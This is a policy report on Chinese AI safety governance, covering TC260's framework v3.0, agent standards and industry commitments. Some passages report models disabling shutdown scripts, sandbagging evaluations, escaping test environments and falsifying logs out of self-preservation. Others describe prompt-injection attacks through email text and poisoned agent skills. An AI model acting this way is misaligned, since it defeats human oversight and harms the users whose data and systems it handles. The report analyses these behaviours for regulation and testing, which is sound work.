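- Inherent risks arise from defects in the technology. There are 17, divided among models, algorithms, data, and computing facilities with their software and suppliers. They include false answers, discrimination, poisoned training data and stolen model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training).
- Application risks arise when people use, misuse or abuse the technology. This group starts with agents, then takes up embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines under AI control, and then cyberattacks.
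- Derivative risks are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 also puts the possibility that AI escapes human control here. The English edition calls this group "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

TC260 distinguishes four kinds of agent failure. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials. It may misunderstand a goal or let someone replace that goal. Its tools may return false data. Its memory may leak information or carry a planted falsehood into later tasks. For robots, the list includes the physical risk that one machine's failure spreads to others through the communication protocol and stops a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles from working.

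The chapter on technical measures follows the same three groups. The governance chapter covers regulation and standards, the ability to govern, company management, international consensus and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new things under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes. Four sets of guidelines then address model developers, those who build and deploy applications, those who operate them and those who use them.

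CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report that includes interviews with the drafting institutes, explains how this division of work is meant to operate. Government departments should improve the rules and standards and monitor the results. Companies should build safety into each stage of a product, from design to retirement. Industry bodies should circulate examples and incident reports.

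The appendices cover risk grading, agents and trustworthy AI. The appendices on grading and trustworthy AI both date from version 2.0. In the Chinese edition, the grading appendix fills about three pages, the trustworthy AI appendix about two, and the agents appendix nine, which suggests that the drafters gave agents particular attention in 2026.

### Loss of control

In version 1.0, TC260 covered loss of control in a single item under ethics. That item described a future in which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. In version 3.0, loss of control appears in the preface, the principles and all three groups of risks.

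TC260 writes in the preface that AI has already shown a tendency to accelerate its own development, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps to build a better system, which is then better at building the next one. TC260 leaves open whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. It does not name a point at which a developer should slow down. Still, the passage is quite a strong statement from a committee whose stated first priority is to promote AI innovation.

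Version 1.0 had four principles. Version 3.0 has a fifth, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Under this principle, TC260 treats agents that get out of control as a prominent risk and calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control.

Much of this wording comes from Xi Jinping, who used nearly the same list in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that studies the danger of losing control of AI, gives the English text. Chinese official documents normally repeat a leader's words, so the repetition is weak evidence of what the drafters think. But it protects the topic, because an engineer who proposes a standard on loss of control can now cite the president as well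 as a technical committee.

The most concrete passage is about models. Among the inherent risks, TC260 lists behaviour that departs from what people expect. To finish a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside this item summarises incidents that the industry has reported:

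- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down. They changed or disabled the shutdown script and went on with the task.
- Some models recognised that they were in an evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores exploited weaknesses in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real systems outside.

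TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a system, to interrupt it and to trust the results of safety evaluations. The last problem affects TC260's own standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which expects a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of forbidden questions in a test. A model that can recognise the test may refuse the questions there and answer them for customers. A bigger question bank would not help much, so evaluators would need tests that look like ordinary use or some way to examine what happens inside the model.

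Resistance to shutdown is easier to measure. A laboratory could give an agent 1,000 long tasks, send a stop instruction at a random moment in each, and count how often all of the agent's processes end within a set time. It could then repeat the test with the shutdown script stored where the agent can edit it. The test could produce a pass rate, which is roughly what a Chinese standard needs, without anyone having to decide whether the model "wanted" to continue.

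By listing these incidents in the catalogue as model defects, next to false answers, TC260 has made them a matter for engineers. An item about AI seizing power in the future, listed under ethics, was much less likely to lead to a test.

A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of Xi's speech, noted that it was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. But the contributor doubted that China's leaders worry about alignment (whether a model's aims match what people intend) in the way that AI safety researchers do. One possible sign that they do was Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks, terms that also name two of TC260's groups. Version 3.0 is better evidence than the speech, because TC260 names insufficient alignment during training as a reason why safety mechanisms fail, and the behaviour in the box is close to what alignment researchers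 study. This shows that the drafters understand the problem, but not how much the leadership cares about it.

Other sources suggest that loss of control had lower priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes an earlier report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked the danger medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, though the government had not yet decided what it thought. Signs of official concern were slightly stronger by September. Just before the release of version 3.0, Wagner and Lindblad reported that China's AI regulator had raised loss of control and the risks of AI in biology.

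Some of the uncertainty comes from the term "loss of control" itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. The paper distinguishes between a system that stops following rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage the system. A delivery robot that drives into a wall meets the first description, but anyone nearby can still switch it off. Version 3.0 uses the term for misbehaving agents and also discusses AI that escapes human control altogether. A Chinese and a foreign official could therefore agree to "prevent loss of control" while one was thinking of faulty agents and the other of human extinction. They would do better to agree to prevent particular behaviours, such as an AI disabling a shutdown script.

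### Weapons, cyberattacks and open-weight models

In Version 1.0, TC260 also wrote that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) says AI could cause a catastrophe by giving malicious people dangerous knowledge or by evading its creators and gathering power. It finds both risks in TC260's framework.

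Version 3.0 is more specific about cyberattacks. TC260 notes that people can now launch complicated attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, while defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail as a whole. It adds that an agent with a legitimate goal may decide to reach it through an attack, and carry that attack out, without any malicious person involved. A second box says that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and got past the limits of their test environments. It attributes the danger to a combination of network access, permission to run programs, and weak isolation or monitoring. An operator can address each of these without waiting for a better model.

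Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more awkward subject in China because its leading developers publish so many of them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw in version 2.0 of the framework a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-weight models. They called the framework a standards roadmap.

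Version 3.0 treats open and closed models as having different weaknesses. TC260 points out that users of an open model can remove, weaken or bypass its safety mechanism, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. If researchers discover that a simple change makes a model help with malware, the company that runs a closed model can correct it for all users the same day. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but the old copies remain. TC260 says that only the vendor sets a closed model's rules, which users cannot adjust and outsiders can hardly audit.

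That comparison is partly fair, but the two problems differ in severity. A user who cannot adjust a safety rule is inconvenienced, while a safety mechanism that anyone can remove gives no protection against a determined attacker. That weakness matters far more once a model can help with biological weapons than when it can only write insults.

In a television interview that 华侨网 reposted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said that version 3.0 of the framework sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. These prohibitions carry no penalty. They also apply to users, who are the hardest people to supervise, and a developer could release a dangerous model without violating them.

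### Grading a system

TC260 has included risk grading in the framework since version 2.0, so that precautions can match the danger. Under the principle of agile governance in version 3.0, the grade depends on the setting in which people use an AI system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

A hypothetical agent renews prescriptions for a pharmacy chain by reading patients' records, deciding whether each renewal is safe and placing the order. The setting is health care, where a wrong decision can injure someone. The level of intelligence is fairly high because the agent interprets records and acts on its own conclusions. The scale is also large, at two million patients. An assessor would give this agent a risk rating near the top of any reasonable range and would probably want a complete log, a way to stop all orders at once and a pharmacist's approval for unusual orders.

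Now suppose that the same chain uses the same model at the same scale to answer questions about opening hours. The grade should be much lower, because a mistake only means a wasted trip for a customer. The method's main attraction is that it grades uses, so a company does not have to apply the precautions needed in a hospital to a shop assistant.

Grading by use works less well for frontier risk. If each dimension is scored from 1 to 5, a laboratory's newly trained model that only twenty researchers can reach would get 5 for intelligence, 1 for scale and perhaps 2 for setting, because it is not yet doing anything in the outside world. The average is 2.7, about the middle of the range. But a model that can escape its test environment is dangerous before it has any customers, and a thief needs only one copy of the weights. If the highest score decided the grade, the same model would get a 5.

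The principle lists the dimensions but doesn't say how to combine them, so a regulator who adopts it has to choose a formula. For ordinary products, an average or a table of combinations is sensible. For the most capable models, a high intelligence score should be enough by itself to require strict precautions.

### How much force it has

In the same interview, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that Version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark. According to China Daily's English report, he said regulators may follow it when they manage the risks of AI products. In the Chinese text from 华侨网, he compares it to a ruler that a regulator can hold up against a company. He also thinks companies that adopt the recommendations will gain users' trust.

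The framework gives officials less to check than the generative AI standard, GB/T 45654-2025, does. Officials can use the standard to ask for a 90 per cent pass rate, but if they use the framework to ask whether a company has thought about agents that exceed their permissions, the company can simply say that it has. The framework is probably most useful as a list of questions for a meeting, or after an accident, when a company has to explain why it ignored a danger that TC260 had described.

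Checking is still incomplete, as one of the drafters has said. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told CNR that the system combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China still needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These problems are more basic than a model hiding its abilities, so if routine tests for them are missing, third parties are unlikely to have reliable tests for deception.

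What has happened to earlier recommendations is a better guide to the framework's influence than its legal status:

| Subject in the framework | Later document | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content (version 1.0) | Regulation and GB 45438-2025, both in force from September 2025 | Binding |
| Response to AI incidents (version 1.0) | TC260 practice guide, September 2025 | Voluntary |
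| Safety of agents (version 3.0) | TC260 practice guide, July 2026; a mandatory standard is in preparation | Voluntary so far |
| Registration of systems above a capability threshold (version 1.0) | No corresponding rule in the filing system | Not adopted |
| Agreed guidelines on catastrophic risk (by 2025) | Version 3.0 repeats the aim | Still an aim |

Labelling is the clearest success. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) identifies it as one of the main reasons enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026. But this success can hardly be attributed to the framework. The CAC published its draft labelling regulation five days after version 1.0 of the framework, so officials must have been preparing both at the same time.

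The practice guides are also closely tied to the framework. TC260 issued its guide to emergency response a week after version 2.0. The guide classifies and grades AI security incidents and explains how to respond, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that it does not explicitly address frontier risks. The guide on agents came out ten weeks before version 3.0. It covers assessment, deployment, operation and decommissioning, according to *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from USITO, an American technology trade office in Beijing. In both cases the framework seems to record what TC260 is already doing as much as it sets the direction.

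Version 1.0, available in English as AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reached a certain threshold, and requiring safety protection throughout their life. This proposal would have mattered most for frontier risk, but it did not become a rule. Unlike filing, it could have applied to a powerful model before its developer offered it to the public. TC260 never gave a number for the threshold, so regulators had nothing to enforce.

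Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that plans for technical standards in early 2025 included frontier risks. But the national standards that TC260 completed that April left them out. A topic's presence in a framework or plan is therefore weak evidence that a standard will follow. The topics that have become standards are mostly those where engineers already knew what to check.

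Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CNR that another route is for industry bodies to bring AI users and security companies together to write group standards, some of which may become industry or national standards. This route could suit a shutdown test, because a few willing companies could try the test before anyone else had to adopt it.

### Export controls and common ground

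One of the 17 inherent risks is political. Under supply-chain safety, TC260 accuses certain countries of using technology monopolies and unilateral measures such as export controls to obstruct development and maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain. It warns that chips, software, tools or services could become unavailable as a result. Version 1.0 contained a similar passage. TC260 names no country, but it clearly means the United States, which has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022.

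For a Chinese hospital or bank, this belongs in the document, because a system that stops working when a supplier withdraws is unreliable, whatever the supplier's reasons. American officials, however, regard the chip controls partly as a safety measure, intended to keep dangerous capabilities from a rival's armed forces. They could not endorse version 3.0 as a whole without accepting that their own policy is an AI safety risk.

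The same difficulty affects the broader talks. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026), a Straits Times column, argues that Beijing wants an equal place in setting AI standards. It recalls that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman sharply criticised an essay on AI safety in which Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. The spokesman spoke on 14 September 2026, the day that TC260 released version 3.0, which includes several of the dangers described in the essay.

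In late October 2026, Wagner and Lindblad reported new Chinese controls on AI exports but did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models. China can still object to particular foreign controls as unilateral or malicious, but it cannot easily object to all of them while restricting some AI exports itself.

Foreign experts can use parts of the framework without accepting all of it. The descriptions of models that disable shutdown scripts or perform worse in evaluations do not refer to national politics, and a laboratory in any country could turn them into tests. There may also be some agreement on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* uses a definition that includes at least billions of dollars of damage, and finds it consistent with both the highest level in China's natural disaster plan and California's AI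 safety law, Senate Bill 53.

In its principles, TC260 calls for countries to coordinate their technical standards and gives a leading role to WAICO, the new intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Governments that stay out of WAICO can still work from the published text. For them, jointly testing whether an AI agent stops when told to would be a more realistic start than issuing a joint statement on the framework.

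## The working group writing standards for AI agents

In early 2026 an open-source program called OpenClaw became popular in China. It connects a language model to a computer's files, web browser and other tools, so the model can carry out a task instead of only describing how to do it. In an April guide to OpenClaw and similar agents, the AIIA (2026) pointed out that the program has system-level permissions and can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. By then Chinese cloud providers offered OpenClaw as a ready-made package, and trials had begun in finance, manufacturing and government.

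Chinese standards bodies spent much of 2026 trying to control the risk that people who install AI agents give them more access than the job requires. For example, an office worker might ask an agent with system-level permissions to sort the day's email, and one message might contain hidden text telling it to send a folder of contracts to an outside address. A chatbot that fell for this trick could only write something foolish, but the agent could send the contracts, even though it didn't need access to them to sort the email.

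### From warnings to a research report

Chinese cybersecurity authorities first issued a series of separate warnings about OpenClaw. TC260 then published a 90-page report on the safety of autonomous agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises the report, which identifies 11 threats, with measures against each, and groups them by four things an agent does: perceiving, planning, remembering and acting.

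This arrangement shows where a developer could stop an attack. In the email example, the agent first reads hidden text as an instruction (perception). It then adds a new step to its task (planning), may keep the false instruction for the next day (memory), and finally sends the files (action). A filter on incoming text might miss the attack, but a limit on which folders the agent can open would still work.

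Most of the 11 threats are near-term operational problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures. The report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which AI Safety in China took as a sign of some concern about loss of control. That may be right, but these precautions also make sense for ordinary operational reasons, since a bank would want them for any program that moves money.

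TC260 proposed eight new standards in the report and gave six of them priority for the next one to two years. Their subjects include testing, secure connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and how to classify agent applications by risk. A general security framework for agents came first on the list, and AI Safety in China called it the most likely early result. The government moved faster than that and approved work on a mandatory standard by the end of June.

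The China Software Industry Association addressed the subject before TC260. Its *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), a voluntary group standard on the security of agents' actions, took effect in October 2025, before the rush to install OpenClaw.

### WG9 and its meetings

TC260 announced its AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026 and invited organisations to join. The group studies the state of AI safety standards, proposes an overall system for them and writes the standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). Members must be legal persons registered in China, work in a related field and accept TC260's rules.

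Eleven days later TC260 opened a "Standards Week" in Zhuhai, in southern China, with a plenary session and nine working group meetings. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) carried the headline "AI Safety Takes Center Stage". Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, addressed the plenary, according to SESEC's published agendas (2026).

WG9 held its second plenary of the year in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards (Trivium Tech's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026)). A group that large can hear objections and vote, but the small drafting groups have to write the standards.

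The third plenary took place on 18 July at Shanghai AI Lab, a large research laboratory that also studies frontier risk. The Sina news column *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reported that members discussed the mandatory agent standard and voted on whether to release six other documents for public comment, one each on AI safety in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services.

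By the end of July, the main documents had reached these stages:

| Document | Rank | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and use of agents | Practice guide | Public comment from 31 March to 15 April; issued on 1 July |
| Interaction between agents | Practice guide | Public comment from 29 July to 12 August |
| AI browsers | Practice guide | Public comment from 29 July to 12 August |
| AI safety in six sectors | Guidance technical documents (GB/Z) | WG9 vote on public comment on 18 July |
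| Security of agent applications | Mandatory standard (GB) | Project approved on 27 June |
| Interconnection of agents | Guidance technical documents (GB/Z) | Published in June |

The interconnection documents come from a separate effort by more than 30 organisations, led by CESI and including Huawei, Tsinghua University and the software company Inspur. They give agents a common way to identify themselves, describe their abilities, find one another and use tools. The official press has reported different totals for these documents. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (赵, 2026) gives seven, while *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (科技日报, 2026) gives eight.

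The standards are mainly meant to make products compatible, but they also help with safety. If every agent has a verified identity, an investigator can find out which one sent a false order and who runs it. *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (Zhu, 2026) reports that MIIT justified the series by saying that international protocols such as MCP and A2A had not produced a consensus and did not fully meet industry's needs. A Chinese agent may therefore identify itself differently from an American one, which would make cross-border incidents harder to trace.

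### The mandatory standard

国家标准委 (2026), the SAC notice that approved the mandatory standard, lists *General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application* first among 29 projects. The CAC is in charge of the project and has entrusted it to TC260. The named drafters are the state-owned telephone company China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency response centre. They have 18 months, six fewer than the rules allow for a mandatory standard, so the text is due around the end of 2027.

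The standard will cover agents offered to the public. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), a telecommunications newspaper article reprinted by Xinhua, describes it as a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. The article lists the main dangers as information leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and departure from the user's intent, and says the drafters want requirements that testers can check.

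Permissions should be fairly easy to check. An inspector could let an agent read a folder but not change it, set a task that would be quicker if the agent could change the files, and see whether it tries. Checking whether an agent has departed from the user's intent is much harder, because two inspectors may disagree about what the user meant. If an agent told to "clear my calendar for Friday" cancels a hospital appointment, it has followed the instruction literally but may not have done what the user wanted. The drafters could deal with part of this by listing actions that always need confirmation, such as payments, deletions and messages to strangers.

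Like filing, a standard limited to public services would miss agents that a developer runs only inside its own company, however capable they are.

### What a developer would have to do

The practice guide TC260 issued on deploying and using agents is for the individuals and organisations that run them. The fullest instructions for developers are in a broader document, TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI applications that the committee released for comment in January. The draft applies to AI applications in any industry, and its glossary includes agents. It covers seven stages of an application's life, from planning to retirement.

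| Subject | Main instructions in the January draft |
|---|---|
| Permissions | On a local server, keep every user, service and process within its authorised access. On a private cloud, set separate permissions for computing power, storage and applications. |
| Limits on autonomy | Keep final control with people. Prevent output that goes beyond the application's business purpose. |
| Logging | Record important operations and decisions, including the choice of model and data sources. Name one person with primary responsibility for safety. |
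| Human intervention | Plan for one-click takeover, return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. Where a machine works near people, give it a stop control that they can easily operate by hand. |
| Testing | Test before deployment, every year afterwards, and again when the risks change. Return to planning if a major change makes the safety design ineffective. |

The draft also sets out how to decide who is competent to do the work. A developer first places the application in one of five risk levels, from low to especially major. Every organisation that builds or runs it then receives a maturity rating for its ability to manage AI safety, which may not be lower than the application's risk level. For example, if a hospital wants a level-four agent that orders medicines and the software supplier is rated three, the hospital must help the supplier improve or find another one. This rule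 could matter more than any technical measure, because it would keep inexperienced companies out of dangerous work. But TC260 refers to the national standards for the risk levels and maturity ratings without giving their numbers, so those standards were probably unfinished when the draft came out.

Testing depends on what the application does. If it generates content, testers check for illegal, false or misleading output. If it controls a machine, they check that the machine does not hit anything or shake violently. If it makes important decisions, they check whether people can understand the result and whether corrupted input changes it. None of these tests involves using the shutdown control. A careful assessor might add such a test, since the draft compares test results with the safety abilities the developer planned, but without one an assessor could approve a shutdown control that nobody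 had ever used.

The instructions on logging also assume that the records are accurate, but agents may falsify them. In a paper, researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, the company now helping to draft the mandatory standard, gave ten leading models tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something malicious. AI Safety in China reported that eight of the models misbehaved in more than 65 per cent of cases and that one trigger was self-preservation. An agent that perceived a threat of shutdown would falsify logs and hide errors. These were artificial dilemmas, so the rate in ordinary work is surely far lower. Still, a developer can easily guard against falsified logs by having a separate system write the log and denying the agent permission to edit it.

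The draft is weakest on limits to autonomy. TC260 does not say how long an agent may work unsupervised, how much it may spend or which actions need approval, so a company could follow the draft and still let an agent with broad permissions run unsupervised all weekend. The draft also has no pass rates like those in the generative AI standard.

The July draft on interaction between agents fills some of the gap by covering identity checks, access control, secure communication and the use of outside tools (MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026)). One danger it addresses is "cascading hallucination", in which one agent gives false information and others act on it. For example, a purchasing agent might wrongly report that a warehouse is empty, and three other agents might order stock before anyone checks.

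Tool makers also need attention. AI Safety in China also described an experiment called SkillJect, in which researchers hid malicious code in the add-on "skills" that coding agents use. The attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time across four models, compared with 11 per cent for cruder attempts. Tightly restricting an agent's permissions, the oldest advice about OpenClaw, is still some of the best because it would limit the damage from such an attack.

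### When something goes wrong

TC260 had already written instructions for accidents. Its practice guide on emergency response, issued in September 2025, is for companies that provide generative AI services. Concordia AI summarised its three types of incident:

- Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output. The examples include a model that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data.
- Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoned training data.
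- Cyberattacks include tampering with a model and flooding a service with traffic until it fails.

The company grades incidents on four levels, based on the importance of the service or data affected, the loss to the business and the harm to society. Level 1, the most serious, includes mass disinformation that threatens national security, and level 2 includes large leaks of sensitive personal data. Level 3 is for significant incidents and level 4 is for general ones.

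Before an incident, the company should appoint a response team, hold drills and keep its test questions up to date. It should also monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, and system traffic, with automatic alerts. When an alert is real, the team classifies the incident and starts the matching plan, which may mean suspending the service or retraining the model. The company must notify regulators of significant incidents, and afterwards it reviews what happened and updates its plans and training.

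This is sensible preparation for a leak or a burst of illegal content. AI-driven cyberattacks are the only frontier risk mentioned, and only briefly. Biological weapons and loss of control are not covered. The grading would also work badly for an agent that escapes. Suppose an agent broke out of a company's test environment and entered another firm's server, but an engineer stopped it before it did any damage. If the server was unimportant, nobody lost money and the public never heard of it, the incident would probably be level 4, if the company counted it at all. Yet the next escape could be far worse. Airlines report near misses because they can reveal as much as a crash, and TC260 could adopt the same rule for any AI system that acts outside its authorised environment.

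Some companies have since promised to share such information. In November 2026, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin, launched a voluntary pact on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Cui (2026) reported in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* that the pact includes automatic cut-offs for abnormal behaviour, joint handling of risks, and measures to prevent agents from exceeding their permissions or getting out of control. The promise to exchange information is the most valuable part if companies keep it, since each would otherwise discover the same faults separately.

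### Who can influence the drafts

The January guide lists 22 drafting organisations. Six are technology companies: ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant. Two are large state banks. The other 14 are mostly government institutes, laboratories and testing centres. CESI is listed first, and its Yao Xiangzhen is the first individual named, as in the generative AI standard. Persuading CESI would be a good first step for a newcomer who wanted to change these documents.

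The list also helps explain the six sector documents that WG9 voted on in July, because it includes institutes under the authorities for broadcasting, education, health and emergency management, as well as the banks. TC260 planned the January guide as the general part of a series that would also include documents for particular industries. The six that WG9 voted on seem to be these industry documents, though at a higher rank.

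None of the 22 is foreign, although foreign companies with a subsidiary registered in China can apply to join WG9.

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, has been admitted to WG9. It is one of the few participants that work mainly on AI safety, including frontier risk, and it has regular contact with specialists abroad. Because it has no products to protect, it should find it easier to propose tests that developers would find awkward, though it is only one of a great many members. It also publishes AI Safety in China, so the many English-speaking readers who rely on that publication for news of TC260 are now getting it from a member of WG9.

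Foreigners can at least observe the working group. SESEC's expert attended several of the Zhuhai meetings and published the titles of the standards under discussion, often well before a draft was public. *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026), from the American trade office USITO, invited comments on the July drafts. TC260 allowed 14 days for comments on those drafts and 15 for the earlier guide on deploying agents, as a second Digital Policy Alert entry shows. A foreign laboratory that had to translate a draft, find a specialist and get a lawyer's approval would struggle to send anything useful in that time.

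The mandatory standard offers a better chance to comment, because its comment period should be the usual 60 days or more. The SAC has also planned an English edition, the only translation among the 29 projects in its notice.

Engineers abroad can comment on related work before that draft appears. In July 2026 four China Mobile employees posted *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) in English at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international body that writes technical standards for the internet. It proposes 55 measures of an agent's security and several ways to test them, including simulated attacks. Anyone may post a draft there, so the proposal has no official standing, and it expires in January 2027. But China Mobile is drafting the mandatory standard, and its four employees have asked for comments from an international audience. A foreign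 engineer could suggest adding a shutdown test and a check that the agent cannot alter its own log.

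## The AI industry alliance and its company safety commitments

China Mobile, which is helping to draft the mandatory standard on agents, has also signed the AI Safety Commitments, a set of general promises. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) launched them on 24 December 2024 with 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. Five more had joined by July 2025. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties, but they cover a company's work from development onwards, whereas filing begins only when the company wants to launch a public service.

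### An alliance run from a ministry institute

Much of the AIIA's direction comes from the government's side, whereas an independent trade association chooses its own leaders and presents its members' views to the government. The president of CAICT, the MIIT institute that houses the secretariat, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general, and a former MIIT vice minister chairs its strategic committee. At the alliance's plenary in February 2026, an MIIT official set out four priorities, one of which combined new safety tools with stronger industry self-regulation, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). Yu's list of tasks for the year also included self-regulation.

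By then the alliance had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups. In 2025 it held 223 events and issued 58 technical specifications. The working groups it added that year, including one on agriculture and another on smart ports, reflect its main purpose of getting AI into use across the economy. Safety is a secondary activity, though the ministry supports it.

Through the arrangement, companies learn early what MIIT wants and have a chance to influence it. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, recalls that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020. These became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer thinks the 2024 commitments could foreshadow policy in the same way.

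If that is right, some companies probably signed to prepare for rules they expected. Refusing would also have been awkward, since the request came from an institute of MIIT, the ministry that supervises their industry. A signature is therefore rather weak evidence of what a company believes about AI risk, but fairly good evidence of what MIIT may later require.

### The six commitments of December 2024

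The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. The last column of the table suggests what an outsider would need in order to check each one.

| Commitment | What the company promises | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organisation | Appoint a head of AI safety and a specialist team; set "realistic" risk baselines; take safety measures for open-source work; manage risks from development to deployment | The team's powers and the baselines themselves |
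| 2. Testing | Have specialists try to make a model misbehave (red-teaming) before each release or update; test large models' reasoning and decisions, and their performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law | Results for each version of each model |
| 3. Data | Detect and deal with poisoned training data; encrypt business data; protect trade secrets, private information and files that users upload | A security audit |
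| 4. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software; carry out penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins; prepare for incidents | A security audit and incident records |
| 5. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's functions, suitable uses, limitations and risks | The published documents |
| 6. Research | Assess risks in new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots; share the findings | The published research |

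Outsiders can check only the last two commitments from public material. The meaning of the first depends heavily on the word "realistic", which translates a Chinese phrase closer to "suited to actual needs". Each company decides what it needs, so two companies could set very different baselines and both keep the promise.

The commitments are a pledge rather than a standard, so the 2017 law that requires companies to meet the standards they declare probably does not apply.

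Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. The first 17 signatories included most of the leading Chinese developers, such as Baidu, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, Zhipu and MiniMax. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, was not among them or the five companies that signed later. Those five were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, none of which is a leading developer of frontier models.

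### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments had persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Chinese commitments were probably modelled on these, since Singer found a lot of similar wording in the two documents, some of it identical.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
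| Risk thresholds | Companies decide in advance which severe risks would be unacceptable | Companies set risk baselines, with no mention of severe harm |
| Red-teaming | Looks for severe threats | Required before every release or update, but no severe threats are named |
| Transparency | Capabilities, limitations and how the company handles risk | Functions, suitable uses, limitations, risks and safety measures |
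| Halting | No development or deployment if the company cannot reduce the risks enough | No such promise |

The most important difference is the promise to halt, which was the focus of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Suppose a developer's red team gets a new model to give usable help with a pathogen, and nobody can find a reliable fix. A company that signed in Seoul has promised not to deploy that model. A company that signed only the AIIA's text, which requires testing and a procedure for dealing with risks, could release the model with a warning in the documentation and still claim to have kept every commitment.

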